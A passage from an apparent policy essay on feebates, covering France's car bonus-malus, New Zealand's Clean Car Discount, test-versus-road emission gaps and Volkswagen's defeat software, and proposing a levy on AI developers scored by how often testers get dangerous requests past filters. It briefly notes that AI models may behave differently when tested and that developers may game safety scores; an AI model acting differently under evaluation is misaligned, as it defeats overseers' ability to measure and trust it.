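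Durrmeyer did not count emissions from manufacturing. At 7 tonnes each, 24,000 extra cars would add about 170,000 tonnes, roughly ten times the increase in driving emissions in her draft. Unless people had only brought their purchases forward, her figures therefore also imply a rise in the first year, though a far smaller one than D’Haultfœuille and colleagues found. It seems safe to say that the 2008 scheme did not cut total emissions by nearly as much as the switch to cleaner cars suggests, but the 9.2 percent rise is much less certain.

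### Who gained and who lost

Durrmeyer mainly studied how the scheme affected different people. She found that it raised overall welfare by €115 million to €119 million a year, counting households, carmakers, the state budget and the value of the pollution. French carmakers did best, with €158 million more in profits. Households also gained before the cost of the scheme was included. She put its net cost to the state at €210 million, or about €24 per household, and once households had paid that in tax they were €39 million worse off.

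Carmakers benefited partly because they kept some of the rebates. A simple price comparison in the draft suggests that only about 54 percent of a rebate or fee reached the buyer. On a car with a €700 rebate, the maker could raise its price by around €320, and on a car with a fee it had to cut its price to keep customers.

The draft also estimates profits by company. PSA, which made Peugeot and Citroën, gained €96 million and Renault €60 million, while Fiat had the largest percentage gain of the big firms at 6 percent. Daimler lost about €13 million, and Porsche's profits from French households fell by almost a third. A feebate on CO2 per car favours firms that already sell small cars, and in France those were mostly French. Durrmeyer found that hardly any other feebate with the same budget and the same effect on average CO2 would have been better for French carmakers.

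The effect on income groups depends on how the state recovers the cost. If every household pays the same amount, the scheme favours people on middle incomes. If households pay in proportion to their income, the scheme shifts money from the richest to the poorest. The sums are small either way. In the draft, average gains before any tax ranged from €19 to €35 per household across income groups.

The scheme also made some local air pollution worse. Diesel cars got better terms because they emit less CO2 per kilometre than petrol cars, but they emit more nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Durrmeyer estimated that the feebate made the average new car emit 0.5 percent more nitrogen oxides and 0.3 percent more particles, but less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The increases were largest in rich, densely populated places, where fewer people had been buying diesels. She describes this as redistribution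 towards poorer and rural areas. But new cars' nitrogen oxide emissions rose most in the places that already had the most nitrogen dioxide in the air.

Durrmeyer also tried feebates that penalised diesel. These feebates limited nitrogen oxides and particles but increased carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and she found no version that reduced every pollutant at once. Swedish boiler operators faced a similar trade-off when measures against nitrogen oxides raised other emissions.

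### Changing taste

Money does not seem to explain all of the switch. D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février (2016), in *Disentangling Sources of Vehicle Emissions Reduction in France*, studied the fall in the average rated emissions of new cars from 156 grams in January 2003 to 136 in December 2008. They estimated what buyers in 18 groups were willing to pay for lower emissions in each period, then simulated the market without each possible cause of the fall.

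They attributed 40 percent of the fall between 2003 and 2008 to a change in what buyers wanted, 14 percent to the feebate's effect on prices, and 13 percent to higher fuel prices. They attributed the remaining 33 percent to changes in the cars on offer and buyers' response to them. Between 2003–2005 and 2008, the amount the average buyer would pay for a car that emitted 10 grams less per kilometre rose by €568.

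The shifts in taste coincided with a colour-coded energy label for new cars, which France introduced at the end of 2005, and the feebate, which followed in January 2008. D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février suggest that the feebate made people pay more attention to emissions, in addition to changing prices. Sales in the 2013 evaluation fit this explanation. The €750 fee cut a model's market share by about 24 percent, while the €2,600 fee, on much more expensive cars, cut it by only about 13 percent. Buyers of the largest cars probably already knew that their cars were polluting, whereas the fee may have been news to the middle group.

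The only evidence that the feebate contributed to the change in taste is the timing, as Durrmeyer points out, and she left that change out of her own study for this reason. The label, the round table and public concern about the climate could all have contributed. The estimate of the price effect looks more reliable. Fourteen percent of a fall of a little over 10 percent is about 1.5 percent, close to the 1.6 percent she found with a different model, though she worked on both studies and their data came from the same source.

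### What a falling average leaves out

The scheme looks most favourable when judged by the average rating of new cars, which fell from 147 grams in October 2007 to 138 in February 2008 and 136 by December. D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février write that, on this evidence, the feebate seems to have had a "huge impact". The average across the models on sale, counting each model once, fell much more slowly over the period and showed no sudden drop in 2008, so most of the change must have come from buyers' choices.

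The average is good evidence that people responded quickly to the scheme. It doesn't measure total emissions, because it divides by the number of cars sold. When a household that would not otherwise have bought a new car buys a small one, the average falls, but total emissions may rise.

In the 2013 evaluation, the average new car emitted 4 percent less and sales rose by 13.2 percent. Multiplying 0.96 by 1.132 gives 1.087, so even if everyone drove the same distance, the new cars sold in spring 2008 would have emitted almost 9 percent more in total than the smaller number sold without the scheme. Replacing old cars would offset some of this increase, while manufacturing and extra driving would add to it.

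France's goal was also an average. The round table wanted new cars to emit an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2020, and a country can meet that target while its total emissions grow. To forecast the total, France would have needed to estimate how many more cars people would buy, what those cars would replace, how far people would drive them and how much making them would emit. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues recommend setting the payments so that total sales stay level or fall.

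The equivalent mistake with AI would be to count only the fall in harm per task when rebates also let careful developers cut their prices. If each task became 10 percent less harmful but people used the services 20 percent more, total harm would rise by about 8 percent, assuming harm grows in proportion to use.

Smaller rebates might not have reduced emissions either. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues simulated a milder schedule that paid €700, €200 and nothing where the real one paid €1,000, €700 and €200. The extra sales almost disappeared, but the long-run emissions savings from the switch to cleaner cars fell from 911,000 to 158,000 tonnes a quarter. Total emissions fell by about 43,000 tonnes, with a margin of error several times larger.

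They do not conclude that feebates are a bad idea, and a comparison with the main alternative, fuel economy standards, does not support that conclusion either. Durrmeyer and Samano (2018), in *To Rebate or Not to Rebate*, simulated both policies in France and the United States, holding the environmental benefit and tax revenue equal. The standards reduced welfare by up to 1.7 times as much as the feebates.

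### The scheme since 2008

The government had said from the start that it would lower the emission thresholds by 5 grams every two years, to keep pace with improvements in cars. In January 2010 it did so, and also cut the rebates of €1,000, €700 and €200 to €700, €500 and €100 (D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin 2011, first version). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) describes yearly adjustments after that, and smaller steps between the classes.

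These changes limit what the 2008 results can show about the later scheme. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues found no increase in emissions under the milder schedule they simulated, which lies between the real schedules of 2010 and 2011. So within a few years France was paying rebates close to the simulated ones.

France has since extended the policy to account for a car's weight and, more recently, to include second-hand electric cars, according to Bousquet, Montero and Sanin (2025), *Evaluating second hand EVs subsidies*. Weight matters for the total effect because making a heavier car emits more CO2, which a charge on exhaust emissions misses.

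Subsidies for used cars reach people whom the 2008 scheme largely missed. Bousquet (2025), in *Greening the car fleet*, notes that companies and high-income households dominate the market for new cars. He finds that people on low incomes respond more to car and fuel prices, and argues that policies aimed at them would be more efficient than general ones. A stronger response to price could also lead to more additional cars, so a forecast for these subsidies needs to separate buyers who replace a petrol car with an electric one from those who add an electric car.

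## Setting and resetting the line between payers and recipients

France's feebate lost money from its first year because buyers and carmakers responded faster than the government adjusted the thresholds. A fund's balance depends on how the government sets the pivot point. It can fix the pivot in advance and revise it on a timetable, or wait until the period ends and use the group's average. Either way, it can set a separate pivot for each class of product.

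| | Fixed in advance | Group average, calculated afterwards | Separate pivot for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers a shortfall | The state or the scheme's reserve | Nobody, because payments always balance | Depends on how the class pivots are set |
| What payers know beforehand | The full payment for any given result | The charge per unit, but not the refund | The same, but averages of small classes jump around more |
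| Does one firm's improvement raise another's bill? | Not until the next revision | Yes, in the same period | Only within the class |

Whether to set the pivot in advance or calculate it at the end of the year depends partly on when people need to know the price. A French car dealer has to quote the fee or rebate on the day of sale, so a pivot calculated at the end of the year would come too late for the buyer. A Swedish boiler operator settles up once a year and can wait, but bears the uncertainty that the French state bore for its car buyers.

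Giving each vehicle class its own pivot weakens the incentive to switch between classes. Suppose the rate is €20 per gram, vans average 200 grams of CO2 per kilometre and small cars average 120. With a single pivot of 150, a buyer who chooses an average small car over an average van receives a €600 rebate instead of paying a €1,000 fee. If each class's pivot is its own average, neither vehicle carries a fee or a rebate, so the buyer gains nothing by switching. Van makers still have a reason to build cleaner vans, and people who need a van no longer pay a fee for an average one. But makers also gain a reason to get large cars reclassified as vans, because the pivot for vans is 80 grams higher, which is worth €1,600 per vehicle.

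### When a forecast is seven grams too high

Suppose a government expects next year's new cars to average 150 grams. It sets the pivot at 150 and the rate at €20 per gram. If the average turns out to be 143, the scheme pays out more than it collects:

deficit per car = t × (p − actual average) = 20 × (150 − 143) = €140

With 2 million cars sold, the scheme loses €280 million.

Moving the pivot to 143 closes the gap only if the average stays there. If cars improve by another 7 grams, to 136, the deficit is €140 per car again. To break even, the pivot has to match the coming year's average, so the government needs a better forecast as well as last year's result. To recover the first year's loss too, the government would have to set the pivot another 7 grams lower, at 129. The same car, rated at 140 grams, would then go from a €200 rebate to a €220 fee in one year.

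The government could instead halve the rate to €10, which would halve the deficit, but each gram saved would then be worth half as much. Moving the pivot changes every car's payment by the same amount, so the difference in payment between any two cars stays the same.

### France's deficits

For 2008 the French state had budgeted €483 million in fees and the same amount in rebates. According to a 2009 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it collected €225 million and spent €439 million. (The gap of €214 million is smaller than the €285 million that D'Haultfœuille and colleagues give, perhaps because some rebates reached the state's accounts months after the sale.)

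Carrez and Mariton (2010), in *Écologie, développement et aménagement durables*, a budget report for the same chamber, give the figures for the next two years:

| Year | Deficit forecast (€ million) | Deficit reported later (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0 | 214 |
| 2009 | 161 | 520 |
| 2010 | 126 | about 500 (estimate from October 2010) |

These deficits average about €410 million a year. The ICCT's *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy* gives an average of €300 million for the first three years, but that is a rough calculation from registrations and payment schedules. The parliamentary figures are probably more reliable, though they are not settled either, since a minister's answer to the Assemblée nationale put the 2009 deficit at about €615 million.

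The forecast failed mainly because the average emissions of new cars fell so quickly. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 89658*, the environment ministry reported that the average fell 16 grams in two years, from 149 at the end of 2007 to 133 at the end of 2009, while the planned cut in the thresholds was 5 grams. Between 2001 and 2007 the average had fallen by only about 1 gram a year.

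The government also chose to leave the thresholds unchanged. It told the Assemblée nationale that it wanted clear and stable rules for buyers and carmakers in 2009, and it accepted a forecast deficit to provide them.

In 2010, rebates cost €710 million instead of the expected €340 million. Carrez and Mariton attribute about €90 million of the extra spending to a separate payment for scrapping old cars, which had helped raise new-car purchases by 10 percent in 2009. They attribute another €100 million to carmakers' own discounts, which on some models doubled or tripled the state's aid. These two causes account for just over half of the overrun, and Carrez and Mariton conclude that the government had underestimated how well carmakers could adapt to the schedule.

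### Notches

Part of that adaptation came from notches in the schedule, which are steps where a tiny change in the measured value changes the payment by a large amount. The table compares the 2008 French schedule with a straight line at €20 per gram.

| Change in a car's rating (g/km) | Gain under the 2008 schedule | Gain under the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 122 to 121 | €0 | €20 |
| 121 to 120 | €500 | €20 |
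| 120 to 101 | €0 | €380 |
| 101 to 100 | €300 | €20 |
| 166 to 165 | €550 | €20 |

A carmaker with a model at 121 grams of CO2 per kilometre had a strong reason to cut one gram, but no reason to cut the next 19. The ICCT reports that manufacturers quickly learned to design cars that tested just below the cut-off points, so France paid much larger rebates for small improvements. Over 200,000 kilometres, a cut of one gram per kilometre saves 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so the state was paying about €2,500 per tonne at the 120-gram step, compared with €100 on the straight line.

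Steps also magnify measurement error. If the test is wrong by one gram, the fee or rebate for a car near the 120-gram step can be off by €500, compared with €20 on the straight line.

The same happened in the United States. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers manipulated their fuel-economy ratings to only just qualify for better treatment under both the Gas Guzzler Tax, a stepped charge on cars with poor fuel economy, and the country's compulsory fuel-economy labels. The result for labels matters for AI because labels don't change tax payments. It suggests that developers could have a reason to aim just above the border between two published grades even before any levy depended on them.

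A straight-line schedule removes the extra reward for reaching a particular number. Firms still have a reason to make their test results look better than they are, because every gram changes the fee or rebate.

### How the income recovered

France's yearly revisions eliminated the scheme's deficit. In 2011 the government lowered the thresholds by another 5 grams, a year ahead of the original plan, and cut the rebates again. A buyer of a car rated at 118 grams got €700 in 2009, €100 in 2010 and nothing in 2011. The scheme has produced a surplus since 2014, according to *Bonus-Malus Vehicle Incentive System in France* (Monschauer and Kotin-Förster, 2018).

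In 2017 the government replaced the steps on the fee side with a continuous line from 126 to 190 grams. The ICCT argues that with such a line, regulators need to adjust only the pivot and slope, which also makes income easier to predict.

The 2018 version was continuous, but its rate per gram varied. The fee was €50 at 120 grams, €1,050 at 140 and €4,050 at 160, so each extra gram added an average of €50 between 120 and 140 grams and €150 between 140 and 160. Only cars below 20 grams, in practice electric ones, qualified for the rebate of up to €6,000. Cars from 20 to 119 grams neither incurred a fee nor qualified for a rebate, so a maker of small petrol cars gained nothing from the scheme by cutting another gram. The fees were meant to cover €261 million of rebates and €127 million of scrapping payments. France had balanced the budget largely by limiting rebates to far fewer kinds of car.

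The yearly revisions were also politically difficult. Monschauer and Kotin-Förster report that three ministries (ecology, economy and industry) had to negotiate each new set of levels, and that consumers often didn't understand the scheme.

In the 2009 report, Hervé Mariton was more pessimistic, concluding that a feebate probably can't be both effective and balanced, because the fee discourages the purchases that pay for the rebates. But a feebate balances at any level of emissions if its pivot equals the average, as it does every year in Sweden's boiler charge. He was right about the politics, though, because balancing the French scheme would have meant raising fees to match the rebates, and the government had promised not to raise the overall tax burden. He recommended paying the fees into the general budget and funding the rebates from it, without trying to match the two.

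### New Zealand's Clean Car Discount

New Zealand designed its scheme to balance over ten years. It began paying rebates for electric and plug-in hybrid cars on 1 July 2021. On 1 April 2022, it began charging buyers of vehicles rated at 192 grams or more and extended the rebates to all vehicles at 146 grams or less. A repayable state grant of about NZ$300 million covered the start-up costs and the gap between early rebates and later fees.

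By the end of 2022 buyers had claimed NZ$312 million in rebates, against NZ$108 million in fees. The Ministry of Transport (2023) warned that the grant would run out in February or March. The number of vehicles earning rebates had already reached the level officials had expected in 2027, while fee income was on forecast. The ministry cited petrol prices, which had risen from about NZ$2 to NZ$3 a litre, and cheaper electric models, neither of which it controlled.

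Comparing NZ$312 million in rebates with NZ$108 million in fees overstates the imbalance, because the scheme charged no fees for nine months of that period. *The cost of fixing the Clean Car Discount deficit is higher emissions* (2023), by the New Zealand economics consultancy Infometrics, compares only April to December 2022, when rebates were still nearly twice fees, at NZ$203 million and NZ$105 million.

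Officials were also late to notice. From August to October 2022 the transport agency took about 20 days to process a rebate claim, which held down the monthly totals. The totals jumped in November, when the agency cut the time to 7 days.

The ministry offered to suspend rebates until fees had built up again, but warned that people would think the bargain had been broken if some buyers kept paying fees while nobody received rebates. It also expected trouble from buyers who had already ordered cars. Ministers instead lent the scheme another NZ$100 million and amended the schedule.

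Rebalancing through lower rebates would weaken the incentive to buy hybrid and electric cars, as Infometrics argued. Infometrics said the same of higher fees, but these widen the price gap between clean and dirty cars. Higher fees do not, however, affect a driver deciding between buying a clean new car and keeping an old one.

A new government ended the scheme on 31 December 2023. NZTA's *The Clean Car Discount ended on 31 December 2023*, the transport agency's final accounts, lists NZ$617 million in rebates, NZ$297 million in fees and NZ$337 million drawn from the state grants. The agency paid 192,100 rebates and charged 128,300 fees, so the average rebate was about NZ$3,200 and the average fee about NZ$2,300. The average fee would have had to be about NZ$4,900 to cover all costs from the same number of fee payers.

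The transport minister, Simeon Brown, gave two reasons for the repeal. The first was the deficit, which he put at NZ$302.5 million in a statement published by Scoop, *Bill To Repeal ‘Ute Tax’ Passed*. The second was fairness to farmers and tradespeople who need utes (pickup trucks) and, as AFMA reported, had few suitable alternatives. A separate pivot for utes would have addressed the fairness complaint but increased the deficit, because utes as a group would no longer have paid for rebates on other vehicles.

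We can't tell from the deficit after two and a half years whether the scheme would have balanced over ten, though the officials' own figures gave little reason for confidence. Officials also estimated that keeping the scheme would have avoided 1.1 to 2.2 million tonnes of CO2 by 2050, according to RNZ's *Scrapping clean car discount cost $138m in fuel savings*.

### Sweden's scheme for vehicles

Sweden also introduced a bonus-malus scheme for light vehicles, separate from its boiler charge. From July 2018 the state paid buyers of low-emission cars a bonus of up to SEK 60,000 and charged a higher annual tax on high-emission cars for their first three years. In November 2022 a new government stopped the bonus for newly ordered cars but kept the higher tax. It argued that low-emission cars now cost about as much to own as petrol and diesel ones.

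The tax went into the general budget and the bonus came out of it, much as Mariton had recommended for France, so ministers could drop one half of the scheme and keep the other. This arrangement stops a deficit from threatening the scheme's own fund, but recipients, unlike the boiler operators, have no claim on the payers' money.

### The ratchet

If firms know that good results this year will tighten next year's pivot, they may hold improvements back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from studies of Soviet factories, where managers who beat the plan received a higher target the following year.

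Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year and could redesign them for €30 million to emit 5 grams less. At €20 per gram, the redesign earns €10 million a year for the six years the model stays on sale. What the carmaker keeps depends on how the government moves the pivot:

| How the pivot moves | Earnings over six years | Worth €30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| On a timetable set in advance | €60 million | Yes |
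| With last year's market average (the maker has a fifth of sales) | €50 million | Yes |
| With the maker's own result last year | €10 million | No |

In the second case, the maker keeps the full €10 million in the first year. After that, its own improvement lowers the average by one gram, which costs it €2 million a year. The ratchet is therefore weak when each firm is a small part of the group and strong when the regulator sets targets firm by firm.

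If the government resets the pivot to the maker's own result every five years, the maker can also gain by delaying an improvement. An improvement made in the last year before a reset earns €10 million before the pivot catches up, but the same improvement made a year later earns €50 million. Fixing the pivot's changes in advance avoids this, but France's scheme went into deficit because its timetable took no account of results.

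### A pivot for AI developers

Test results for AI safeguards can improve or worsen within months as developers improve their filters and other people publish new ways around them. Suppose the score is the share of dangerous requests that testers get past a model's filters, the levy rate is $1 million per percentage point, and the regulator has fixed the pivot at 5 percent for the year. If better filters bring the average score down to 2 percent, the fund owes each developer an average of $3 million. If a new attack then raises the average score to 12 percent, each developer owes the fund an average of $7 million.

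Setting the pivot at the group average would keep the fund balanced in both cases, but the average developer would pay nothing after the attack. A regulator could instead use the group average or the fixed standard, whichever is lower. When the average is 2 percent, the pivot is 2 percent and payments equal rebates. When the average is 12 percent, the pivot stays at 5 percent and developers as a group pay more than they receive. The fund can run a surplus but never a deficit, so an overly generous standard would not cost the state money as it did in France.

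The score would also have to cover the whole period. A developer whose filters fail 12 percent of the time in the first two months of the year and 3 percent in the other ten should score 4.5 percent. A single test in December would record 3 percent, and it would give developers a reason to delay improvements until just before the test.

Testers will keep changing the tests, because old ones become too easy or leak into training data. Each time, they could run the old and new versions on the same models. If the average rises from 4 to 9 percent only because the new test is harder, the regulator should raise the standard to match. Otherwise, developers will pay more even though their models are no riskier. This correction is imperfect, since a new test may also change the gaps between developers.

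The regulator should pay rebates only after it has closed the accounts for the period, as in the Swedish boiler scheme, so that late results don't drain the fund. Developers would then have to plan without knowing their bills. A limit on how far the pivot can fall in a year would help them, but it would make a deficit possible again, so the fund would need a reserve to cover it.

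## Checking that the test matches real use: car emissions

Sweden's charge relies on instruments that measure chimney emissions all year. France's feebate used a rating from a laboratory test that each car model passed before it went on sale. By 2017 the average new European car emitted 39 percent more CO2 on the road than its rating. A carmaker could earn rebates by lowering a car's rating without reducing its emissions on the road by much.

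### The old laboratory test

Until 2017 European ratings came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a procedure last amended in the 1990s. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car stationary on rollers. The test lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. Technicians measured the CO2 in the exhaust and divided it by the distance.

The test rollers had to be set to resist the wheels as much as the road and air would. Manufacturers based these settings, called road load coefficients, on their own measurements, and low values made a car look more efficient. The rules allowed a laboratory temperature of 20 to 30 °C and let the driver deviate from the prescribed speed by up to 2 km/h, and the air conditioning stayed off. The authorities accepted the manufacturer's declared CO2 value if the measured value was no more than 4 percent higher.

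With that last tolerance alone, a car measured at 124 grams per kilometre could be sold with a rating of 120, which in France in 2008 raised the rebate from €200 to €700.

### How the gap grew

For *From Laboratory to Road*, the sixth update in an ICCT series, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) collected fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from drivers' online logs, company fuel cards and magazines' test drives. The report gives the gap between real fuel use and the official rating as a percentage of the rating.

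| Year | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | all sources |
| 2009 | 17% | ICCT estimate |
| 2011 | 24% | German drivers' logs only |
| 2014 | 38% | 2015 edition of the series |
| 2016 | 40% | all sources |
| 2017 | 39% | all sources |

The 2009 figure appears in an audit by the European Court of Auditors (2024), *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, and the 2014 figure in a summary by the Global Fuel Economy Initiative. The rows are not strictly comparable, but all 15 sources that Tietge and colleagues used show the same upward trend. Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, though a German household survey designed to be representative gave similar results.

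Average ratings fell 30 percent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams. With the gap between test and road emissions added, emissions on the road fell 10 percent, from about 184 to 165 grams. The auditors found the same pattern after the EU introduced CO2 targets for carmakers. Between 2009 and 2019, ratings fell 16 percent and on-road emissions fell less than 7 percent.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the increase to carmakers optimising for the test and using its loopholes. They cite one estimate that laboratory tolerances account for more than half of the gap, and another that road load values account for more than a third. The estimates come from separate studies, so their sum is only a rough total. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model, which supports this explanation. Equipment that the test ignored, such as air conditioning, accounts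 for a smaller part.

### Volkswagen's software

A car that benefited from these tolerances worked the same way in the laboratory as on the road, but Volkswagen's diesels did not. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the nitrogen-oxide controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

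The software, unlike the tolerances, was illegal, and a regulator needs different methods to deal with each. It can find tolerances by reading its own rules and remove them by tightening those rules. A stricter laboratory test does not help against software that recognises laboratory tests, and the same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when tested. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

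The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, and it does not explain the CO2 gap.

### Who gains from a gamed rating

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the average driver spends about €400 a year more on fuel than the rating implies, which suggests that drivers lose when carmakers game the rating. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) reach a different conclusion about the overall effect on buyers. They used a model in which carmakers can either meet a CO2 policy honestly or game the rating, and ran simulations calibrated to the EU.

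In the model, false ratings lead some buyers to choose the wrong car. But gaming is also cheaper than making the car more efficient, and competition passes part of that saving on to buyers as lower prices. The price effect was much larger over a wide range of assumptions, so buyers came out ahead even when they believed the false ratings. In a summary of a 2018 draft, Reynaert and Sallee put the harm from mistaken choices at about a tenth of the price effect.

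The €400 does not contradict this, because it is the difference between a driver's fuel bill and the bill the label implies. Reynaert and Sallee also count what honest compliance would have added to the price of the car. Their result comes from a simulation and depends on how much of that avoided cost carmakers pass on to buyers. It also covers only the effect on buyers, while the policy is meant to cut emissions, which fell by less than half as much as the ratings did.

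Reynaert and Sallee also found that a corrective policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest. Developers who report test scores honestly while nothing depends on them may stop once the scores determine their payments under an AI levy, and they would then put pressure on rivals who stayed honest.

### What a gap does to a feebate

The damage depends mostly on whether the gap between test and real-use emissions is the same for every car. The table uses a levy rate of €20 per gram and sets the pivot at each group's average.

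| Car | Gap | Rating (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Payment by rating | Payment by road emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 140 | rebate of €400 | rebate of €560 |
| B | 40% | 120 | 168 | none | none |
| C | 40% | 140 | 196 | fee of €400 | fee of €560 |
| | | | | | |
| D | 9% | 125 | 136 | fee of €100 | rebate of €87 |
| E | 26% | 115 | 145 | rebate of €100 | fee of €87 |

For cars A, B and C, the gap between test and road emissions does not change their order, and it reduces every payment by the same proportion. A gram saved on the road earns about €14 instead of €20, which the government can correct by raising the rate by 40 percent.

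Changing the rate can't fix the payments for D and E, because the cleaner car is charged the fee and the dirtier one gets the rebate. Their gaps are real averages for ordinary cars registered between 2021 and 2023, 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault and Fiat (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff 2026, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*). With those gaps, a Renault has to be rated more than 13 percent lower than a Toyota to emit less on the road. The differences don't prove gaming, since they also reflect the kinds of cars each maker sells and how people drive them.

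A gap between test and road emissions that every car shares can still cost the state money if it grows. Suppose the average car keeps emitting 168 grams on the road while the gap widens from 20 to 40 percent. The average rating then falls from 140 to 120, and a scheme with its pivot fixed at 140 pays out an average of €400 per car even though road emissions haven't fallen.

### A better laboratory test

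From 2017 the EU phased in the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23.25 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Optional equipment | ignored | counted |

The new test worked fairly well for ordinary cars. For cars registered in 2018, German drivers' logs show a gap of 30 percent between real use and the old ratings, but only about 8 percent between real use and the new ones. The gap with the new ratings has since risen gradually to about 12 percent in the logs.

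The EU also introduced on-road tests with portable instruments, which became compulsory for most new cars in September 2019. These tests check nitrogen oxides, so they address the Volkswagen problem but don't verify a car's CO2 rating.

### Fuel meters in every car

Since 2021 new cars with a combustion engine have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they burn and the distance they drive. Makers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and since May 2023 member states have had to collect them at roadworthiness tests.

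The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), the first official analysis, covered 617,000 cars registered in 2021. The gap was 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesels. A few makers supplied most of the data, and their cars were heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues later analysed almost 8 million cars and weighted the results to match all registrations:

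| Year of registration | Ordinary cars, including hybrids that don't plug in | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The 2023 figures are less certain, because they cover only 13 percent of that year's ordinary cars.

Plug-in hybrids have such large gaps mainly because the WLTP rating relies on a utility factor, the share of the distance that a driver is expected to cover on electricity. In practice people charge these cars much less often than the formula assumes, so the rating can be far too low even if the test measures the engine and the battery correctly.

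Under a feebate of €20 per gram, based on the Commission's 2021 averages, the buyer of a plug-in hybrid would have been about €2,180 better off than the buyer of a petrol or diesel car, because the hybrid's rated emissions were 109 grams lower. On the road the difference was 41 grams, worth about €820.

The newest data, from the European Environment Agency, cover 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024. T&E, a campaign group that opposes counting plug-in hybrids towards climate targets, analysed the data in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. According to its analysis, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams on the road against an average rating of 24. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams. The plug-in hybrids' ratings had fallen by 15 percent in a year, while their emissions on the road had risen by 5 percent.

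Meter data revealed the error, but the EU has been slower to correct it. It adopted a more realistic utility factor in two steps, for 2025 and 2027, and T&E reports that the carmakers' association is lobbying to cancel the second. Between 2018 and 2023, the average emissions rating of all new cars fell by 28 percent, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Without battery-electric cars, on-road emissions fell by only 1 percent.

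### Three checks to copy

Random re-testing means that somebody other than the maker tests ordinary products, without warning, after they have gone on sale. The EU requires checks of this kind, but national authorities have not done all of them. Makers must test one car in every 5,000 they produce, and national authorities must attend at least one of these tests per maker every three years. The Court of Auditors found that in 2020 and 2021 German officials attended tests on 79 cars, Italian officials on two and Dutch officials on none. The pandemic partly explains the low attendance. Authorities must also test cars already on the road for air pollutants. In 2022 Germany tested 69 of the required 108, and Italy tested none because it could not find a contractor. Authorities also struggled to find suitable cars.

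Independent testing of cars in use has long been routine in the United States. In a 2017 statement republished by Brave New Europe, Uwe Tietge of the ICCT credited this testing for the gap between test results and real use growing much less there than in Europe. For AI, the regulator could choose test dates at random and test the version that customers actually use, which is easier to obtain than a second-hand car with a full service history.

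Measuring real use reduces dependence on any one test. This is easier for cars, because fuel and distance are simple to record. Counting harmful responses in an AI model's live traffic requires someone to judge each one, and the developer holds the records. Results also depend on the customer. In 2017, the gap between test results and real use was about 6 percentage points larger for company cars than for private cars, probably because company car drivers go faster and care less about fuel. A developer with riskier customers might likewise score worse with the same safeguards.

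Europe has yet to adopt repayment as a check. The Commission has to assess by 2026 whether, from 2030, to adjust makers' results for growth in the gap between test and real-world emissions. Díaz and colleagues propose starting in 2027, by tightening the future targets of makers whose gaps have widened. This would compensate for growth in the gap but not for the existing gap.

A feebate could recover money directly from makers with a larger gap than average. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 cars rated at 120 grams, with a gap of 26 percent when the average is 19 percent. Its cars emit as much as cars rated at about 127 grams with the average gap, so at €20 per gram it would owe about €14 million for the difference. The calculation ignores the part of the gap that all makers share, since that part doesn't change how they rank.

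The amount a regulator should reclaim depends on its chance of catching a maker that games the test. If it re-tests one model in ten and a maker it catches only has to return the €14 million it gained, gaming is profitable on average, because the maker keeps the money nine times out of ten. The bill would have to exceed €140 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. With meters in every car, detection is close to certain, so returning the money with interest is nearly enough. An AI regulator that could run only occasional re-tests would need large penalties, or would have to hold back rebates until it had results from real use.

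## Whether AI safety can be measured as a pollutant is

New cars have meters that show how much fuel they use on the road, but nobody has built a comparable meter for the safety of a frontier AI model. Testers have published many numbers about AI safety, though, and a levy needs at least one that is enough like a kilogram of nitrogen oxides to base charges and rebates on.

### Eight conditions that nitrogen oxides met

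1. They have a physical unit, the kilogram.
2. Scientists know how they do damage, and more of them does more damage.
3. Kilograms from different plants add up to a meaningful total.
4. Calibrated instruments measure them at the source, all year.
5. Every plant's instruments have to meet the same rules, and an accredited laboratory checks them.
6. The errors are small beside the differences between plants. In 2024 the Swedish wood industry emitted about two and a half times as much per GWh as the chemical industry, so a 10 percent error in both readings would not have reversed their order.
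7. A plant has no cheap way to lower the reading without lowering the emissions.
8. All plants share one output, useful energy, by which to divide the emissions.

Sweden left out sources that failed some of these conditions, such as recovery boilers and small plants.

A levy can still work when its measurements are noisy. If the charge rises in a straight line with measured risk, errors that average out to zero make a firm's bill less predictable but leave its average bill correct. Each real improvement still lowers that average by the right amount. Errors that a firm can push in its own favour do more damage, because the firm then earns money by manipulating the measurement, as carmakers did with their ratings.

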